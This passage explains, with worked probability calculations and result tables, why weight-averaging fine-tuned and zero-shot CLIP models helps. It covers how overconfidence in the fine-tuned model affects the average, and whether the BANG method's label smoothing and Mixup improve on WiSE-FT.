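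Lin and colleagues' Proposition 4 gives a more general result for the three-class example from the previous section, in which each model has two invariant votes and three spurious ones. Each model has two layers: a feature selector, which picks out the features that the model uses, and a classifier, which turns them into logits. Lin and colleagues multiply both layers of the second model by $\lambda$, which multiplies its logits by $\lambda^2$. For $\lambda > 1$, its predictions stay the same but its confidence rises. With logits of (2, 1, 1), for example, the probability of the top class rises from 0.58 at $\lambda = 1$ to 0.99 at $\lambda = \sqrt5$.

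Because the models share no features, the weight average simply adds the first model's votes to $\lambda^2$ times the second model's. Define a model's lead as its votes for the right class minus its votes for one of the wrong classes. The lead is $-1$ if all three spurious features point to that wrong class and 5 if they all point to the right one. When $\lambda^2 > 5$, there are three cases:

1. The second model has a lead of $-1$ over one wrong class. The average is wrong, because the first model's lead is at most 5. With two possible wrong classes, the probability is $2(p/3)^3 = 2p^3/27$.
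2. The second model's lead over one wrong class is zero, because two of its spurious features point there and the third points to the other wrong class. The probability is $2p^3/9$, and the first model breaks the tie. It gets this wrong with probability $p^3/27$ and is itself tied with probability $p^3/9$, which counts as half an error.
3. The second model leads over both wrong classes, and the average is right.

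The accuracy is therefore

$$1 - \frac{2p^3}{27} - \frac{2p^3}{9}\left(\frac{p^3}{27} + \frac{p^3}{18}\right) = 1 - \frac{2p^3}{27} - \frac{5p^6}{243}.$$

At $p = 0.9$ this is 93.5%, compared with 97.3% for a balanced average and 86.5% for one model. The same method of counting gives the accuracy for smaller differences in scale:

| $\lambda^2$ | Accuracy of the average at $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|
| From 1 to just under 2 | 97.3% |
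| Between 2 and 3 | 96.0% |
| Between 3 and 4 | 94.6% |
| Between 4 and 5 | 93.9% |
| Above 5 | 93.5% |

At scales below 2, the larger scale only breaks some ties in the second model's favour. This does not reduce accuracy here, because the two models are equally accurate.

Even above 5, the average is 7 points more accurate than a single model, but only because of ties. The second model is tied on 16.2% of cases. Alone, it would get half of them wrong, but adding the first model's votes breaks nearly all of these ties correctly. Exact ties are rare with real logits, so if the difference in scale were large enough, a real average would be about as accurate as the larger-scale model alone.

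This matters most when the larger-scale model is the worse one. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues represent a WiSE-FT pair by a pre-trained model with 2 invariant and 4 spurious features and a fine-tuned model with 1 and 6. If the fine-tuned model's logits are multiplied by $s$, the ratio $t$ from the previous section, which rises with accuracy, becomes

$$t = \frac{2.4 + 1.6s}{\sqrt{4 + 6s^2}}$$

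at $p = 0.9$. The pre-trained model alone has $t = 1.20$ and the fine-tuned model 0.65 (the paper prints 0.97, but its formula gives 0.65). The average has $t = 1.26$ at $s = 1$, but only 1.06 at $s = 2$, so doubling the fine-tuned model's logits makes the average worse than the pre-trained model. The best value of $s$ is about 0.44, where $t$ is 1.37. Reducing the influence of a weaker model can therefore help even if that model is not overconfident.

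### The overconfidence of fine-tuned CLIP

Lin and colleagues measured a model's confidence on an image as the largest probability it gives to any class. In a well-calibrated model, mean confidence matches accuracy. They found that zero-shot CLIP was well calibrated on ImageNet and its variants, whereas the fine-tuned model was highly overconfident, especially on the variants. On ImageNet-A, the fine-tuned model's accuracy was 0.37 and its mean confidence was over 0.7.

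A common remedy for overconfidence is to divide a model's logits by a constant called the temperature. Calibrated output ensembles, which Ananya Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2022, set the temperature using in-distribution data before averaging the models' outputs. When Lin and colleagues calibrated fine-tuned CLIP this way, its confidence roughly matched its accuracy on ImageNet. On ImageNet-A, however, its confidence was still over 0.6, while its accuracy was below 0.4.

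*Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) compared the fine-tuned model's accuracy and calibration after each epoch with how far its logits had moved from the original CLIP's. Continued fine-tuning changed confidence more than it improved classification, and calibration got worse as the logits moved further from CLIP's. Overconfidence was more severe in the failure that the paper illustrates, but fine-tuning could also produce underconfidence, so a method that always lowers confidence could sometimes make calibration worse.

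These measurements do not show that the fine-tuned model dominates a weight average. Calibration compares a model's confidence with its own accuracy, but a model's influence on the average depends on how its logits compare with the other model's. If both models were perfectly calibrated, the fine-tuned model would still be more confident than the zero-shot model on ImageNet, where it is 13 points more accurate, and its extra influence would be justified.

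Morelli and colleagues provide some evidence that an overconfident model does not dominate the average. They compared CLIP's image representations using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same images, up to a maximum of 1.

| | Similarity to zero-shot | Similarity to fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two models' representations | 0.67 | 0.82 |
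| WiSE-FT (average of the weights) | 0.83 | 0.59 |

The fine-tuned model dominated the average of representations, but the weight-averaged model was closer to the zero-shot model. CKA measures similarity across a whole set of images, so the fine-tuned model could still dominate on many individual images. But the result shows that a model can have more influence over an average of activations than over an average of weights.

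### The BANG procedure

BANG changes only the fine-tuning step of WiSE-FT:

1. Start from pre-trained CLIP and fine-tune it on ImageNet with label smoothing, Mixup or both. Lin and colleagues otherwise used the standard WiSE-FT settings.
2. Average the resulting weights with the pre-trained weights, as in WiSE-FT.

Label smoothing changes the training target. Ordinary cross-entropy asks for a probability of 1 for the correct class, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between its logit and the others grows. With smoothing of 0.2, the target for the correct class is 0.8 and the other classes share the remaining 0.2 equally. For smoothing $\varepsilon$ and $K$ classes, the loss on an image is lowest when the correct class's logit exceeds each of the others by

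$$\ln\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(K-1)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With 1,000 classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this gap is about 9.1. Any larger gap increases the loss, so training no longer rewards unlimited confidence.

Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. For example, a blend of 70% cow photograph and 30% dog photograph has a target of 0.7 for cow and 0.3 for dog, so the model has to learn to give intermediate probabilities. *On Mixup Training* (2019) had already found that label smoothing and Mixup reduce overconfidence in image classifiers, with Mixup generally doing better. Lin and colleagues found that both methods also reduced overconfidence in fine-tuned CLIP, on ImageNet and on the variants.

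The table gives their results for CLIP ViT-B/16, including three kinds of data augmentation that they used as controls. "Variants" is the mean over the five ImageNet variants.

| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, ImageNet | Averaged, ImageNet | Fine-tuned, variants | Averaged, variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (WiSE-FT) | 81.3 | 81.7 | 53.8 | 63.0 |
| Label smoothing, 0.05 | 82.0 | 82.2 | 53.6 | 63.6 |
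| Label smoothing, 0.10 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 54.3 | 63.9 |
| Label smoothing, 0.20 | 82.1 | 81.7 | 53.7 | 63.4 |
| Mixup | 83.0 | 81.5 | 56.8 | 64.7 |
| Mixup and label smoothing, 0.05 | 83.0 | 81.6 | 56.7 | 64.9 |
| Random flips | 81.3 | 81.8 | 53.3 | 63.1 |
| Random rotations | 81.4 | 81.7 | 53.3 | 63.1 |
| Random colour changes | 81.4 | 81.7 | 54.2 | 63.4 |

The best version of BANG scored 1.9 points higher than WiSE-FT on the variants. About 60% of that gain came from ImageNet-A, where accuracy rose from 52.2 to 58.2. The gains on the other four variants were between 0.3 and 1.6 points.

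BANG also compares well with the newer methods from the first section. On the four variants that Morelli and colleagues used, its mean is about 66.5, against 64.6 for SAE-FT and 64.4 for StarFT. Those two methods do better on ImageNet itself, at 82.9 compared with BANG's 81.6. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different papers and training runs.

### Better calibration or a better fine-tuned model

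Mixup raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the variants from 53.8 to 56.8 before any averaging. The averaged model's accuracy rose by only 1.7 points, which means much of BANG's gain could come from having a better model to average.

Label smoothing offers a cleaner comparison. With smoothing of 0.05 and 0.20, the fine-tuned models were slightly worse on the variants than the ordinary one, but their averages were 0.6 and 0.4 points better. Unless those gains are noise, something other than the fine-tuned model's own OOD accuracy must explain them.

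The controls are a reason for caution about such small differences. Flips and rotations each raised the average by 0.1 points, and colour changes raised it by 0.4, as much as label smoothing at 0.20 did. Yet Lin and colleagues report that none of the three augmentations reduced overconfidence.

Label smoothing also failed to help on ImageNet-R. With smoothing of 0.10, the averaged model's accuracy fell from 78.7 to 78.2, although the fine-tuned model was less overconfident. The fine-tuned model was also 2.3 points less accurate on that test set, which may have cancelled any benefit from better calibration.

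In a broader control, Lin and colleagues took many ordinary fine-tuned models, trained with four learning rates, six training lengths and two learning-rate schedules, and averaged each with pre-trained CLIP. They plotted the average's OOD accuracy against the fine-tuned model's. The points followed a curve, and BANG's average was above it. This is their best evidence that BANG does more than make the fine-tuned model more accurate. It does not isolate the effect of confidence, because Mixup could also change which features the model learns.

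In two further experiments, Lin and colleagues kept the ordinary fine-tuned model and changed only its share of the average. In the first, they averaged the encoders equally and varied $\alpha$ for the final classifier. In the second, they varied $\alpha$ for the whole network. In both, they tried values from 0.2 to 0.5 and chose the best one for each OOD test set.

| Method | Mean of the five variants |
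|---|---|
| WiSE-FT | 63.0 |
| Varying the classifier's share | 63.0 |
| Varying the whole network's share | 64.1 |
| BANG with Mixup and label smoothing | 64.9 |

Lin and colleagues describe the second experiment as dividing the fine-tuned weights by a constant to reduce overconfidence. If the constant is $c$, then

$$\tfrac12\left(\theta_{pre} + \frac{\theta_{ft}}{c}\right) = \frac{1+c}{2c}\left[\frac{c}{1+c}\,\theta_{pre} + \frac{1}{1+c}\,\theta_{ft}\right].$$

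The expression in square brackets is the usual WiSE-FT average with $\alpha = 1/(1+c)$, so $c = 4$ gives $\alpha = 0.2$. The experiment left out the factor in front, which amounts to running WiSE-FT with a smaller $\alpha$.

Wortsman and colleagues had already reached 63.5 on the variants with a single $\alpha$ of 0.4. The remaining 0.6 points probably come from choosing $\alpha$ separately for each test set, which requires labelled data from that set. BANG reached 64.9 without this tuning, which is a practical advantage. Label smoothing alone did not beat the tuned average.

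The failure of the first experiment is harder to reconcile with the theory. Lin and colleagues say it failed because the encoder's features are still biased towards the fine-tuned model. But in the example behind Proposition 4, dividing the second model's classifier by $\lambda^2$ would restore the balance completely, because each classifier responds only to its own model's features. Real networks share features, so the example may not apply to them. A simpler reason may also be that fine-tuning barely changes the classifier, which starts out identical to the pre-trained one. The proportions in which one mixes the two would then hardly matter.

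### What the rival explanations predict

Balanced confidence helps whether the models' errors come from spurious features such as backgrounds, random details of training or damage from fine-tuning. Suppose two models provide independent evidence about an image and all classes are equally common. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class $k$ given both models' evidence is proportional to $P_1(k)P_2(k)$. The best prediction therefore comes from adding the log-probabilities, which is equivalent to averaging the logits if both models are calibrated. If one model's logits are too large by a factor $s$, the average gives its evidence $s$ times the weight it should have.

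The variance view makes the same prediction. Take two models with independent, normally distributed margins, each with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and multiply the second model's margins by $s$. The ratio of the average's mean margin to its standard deviation is

$$\frac{1+s}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}\cdot\frac{\mu}{\sigma}.$$

The average is most accurate at $s = 1$. With $\mu/\sigma = 0.5$, its accuracy is 76% at $s = 1$, 75% at $s = 2$ and 72% at $s = 5$, compared with 69% for one model. As in Proposition 4, a moderate imbalance does little harm, but a large one removes much of the gain. Here, however, random errors could account for all the variation in the margins.

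If the preservation view is right, a smaller $\alpha$ should help on data where fine-tuning did damage, because it undoes more of the fine-tuning. Morelli and colleagues found that only 19% of the features in CLIP's original representations survived ordinary fine-tuning, and that WiSE-FT raised this to 43%. The rescaling experiment may have worked by restoring even more of these features.

BANG could work partly in the same way if label smoothing and Mixup keep the fine-tuned model closer to the pre-trained one. Averaging raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.4 points after ordinary fine-tuning but lowered it by 1.5 points after Mixup, as one would expect if BANG shifted the balance towards the pre-trained model. Measuring how far each fine-tuned model had moved from CLIP would test this. The flatness view has no clear implication for the two models' relative confidence.

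Lin and colleagues also counted the images that the averaged model got right when only the pre-trained model was right. These made up 10.6% of the variants with WiSE-FT and 13.4% with BANG. This increase of 2.8 points is larger than BANG's overall gain of 1.9. When only the pre-trained model was right, the fine-tuned model's wrong answer was typically confident enough to outweigh the right one with WiSE-FT, but with BANG the right answer outweighed the wrong one on average.

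So BANG seems to help mainly by making the average agree with the pre-trained model more often when that model is right. This supports the claim that an overconfident model can spoil the average, but it gives little reason to prefer the spurious feature explanation. That explanation's more distinctive claim is that averaging corrects errors when two models rely on cues that point to different wrong classes.

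An experiment with planted cues could connect the two claims. The experimenter would average the outputs of two fixed models and vary the temperature of one, which changes its confidence but not its features or accuracy. If spurious cues cause the harm, a confidence imbalance should reduce accuracy most on images where the models' cues conflict, and much less once the experimenter makes those cues neutral. If random errors cause the harm, the imbalance should still reduce accuracy when the cues are neutral.
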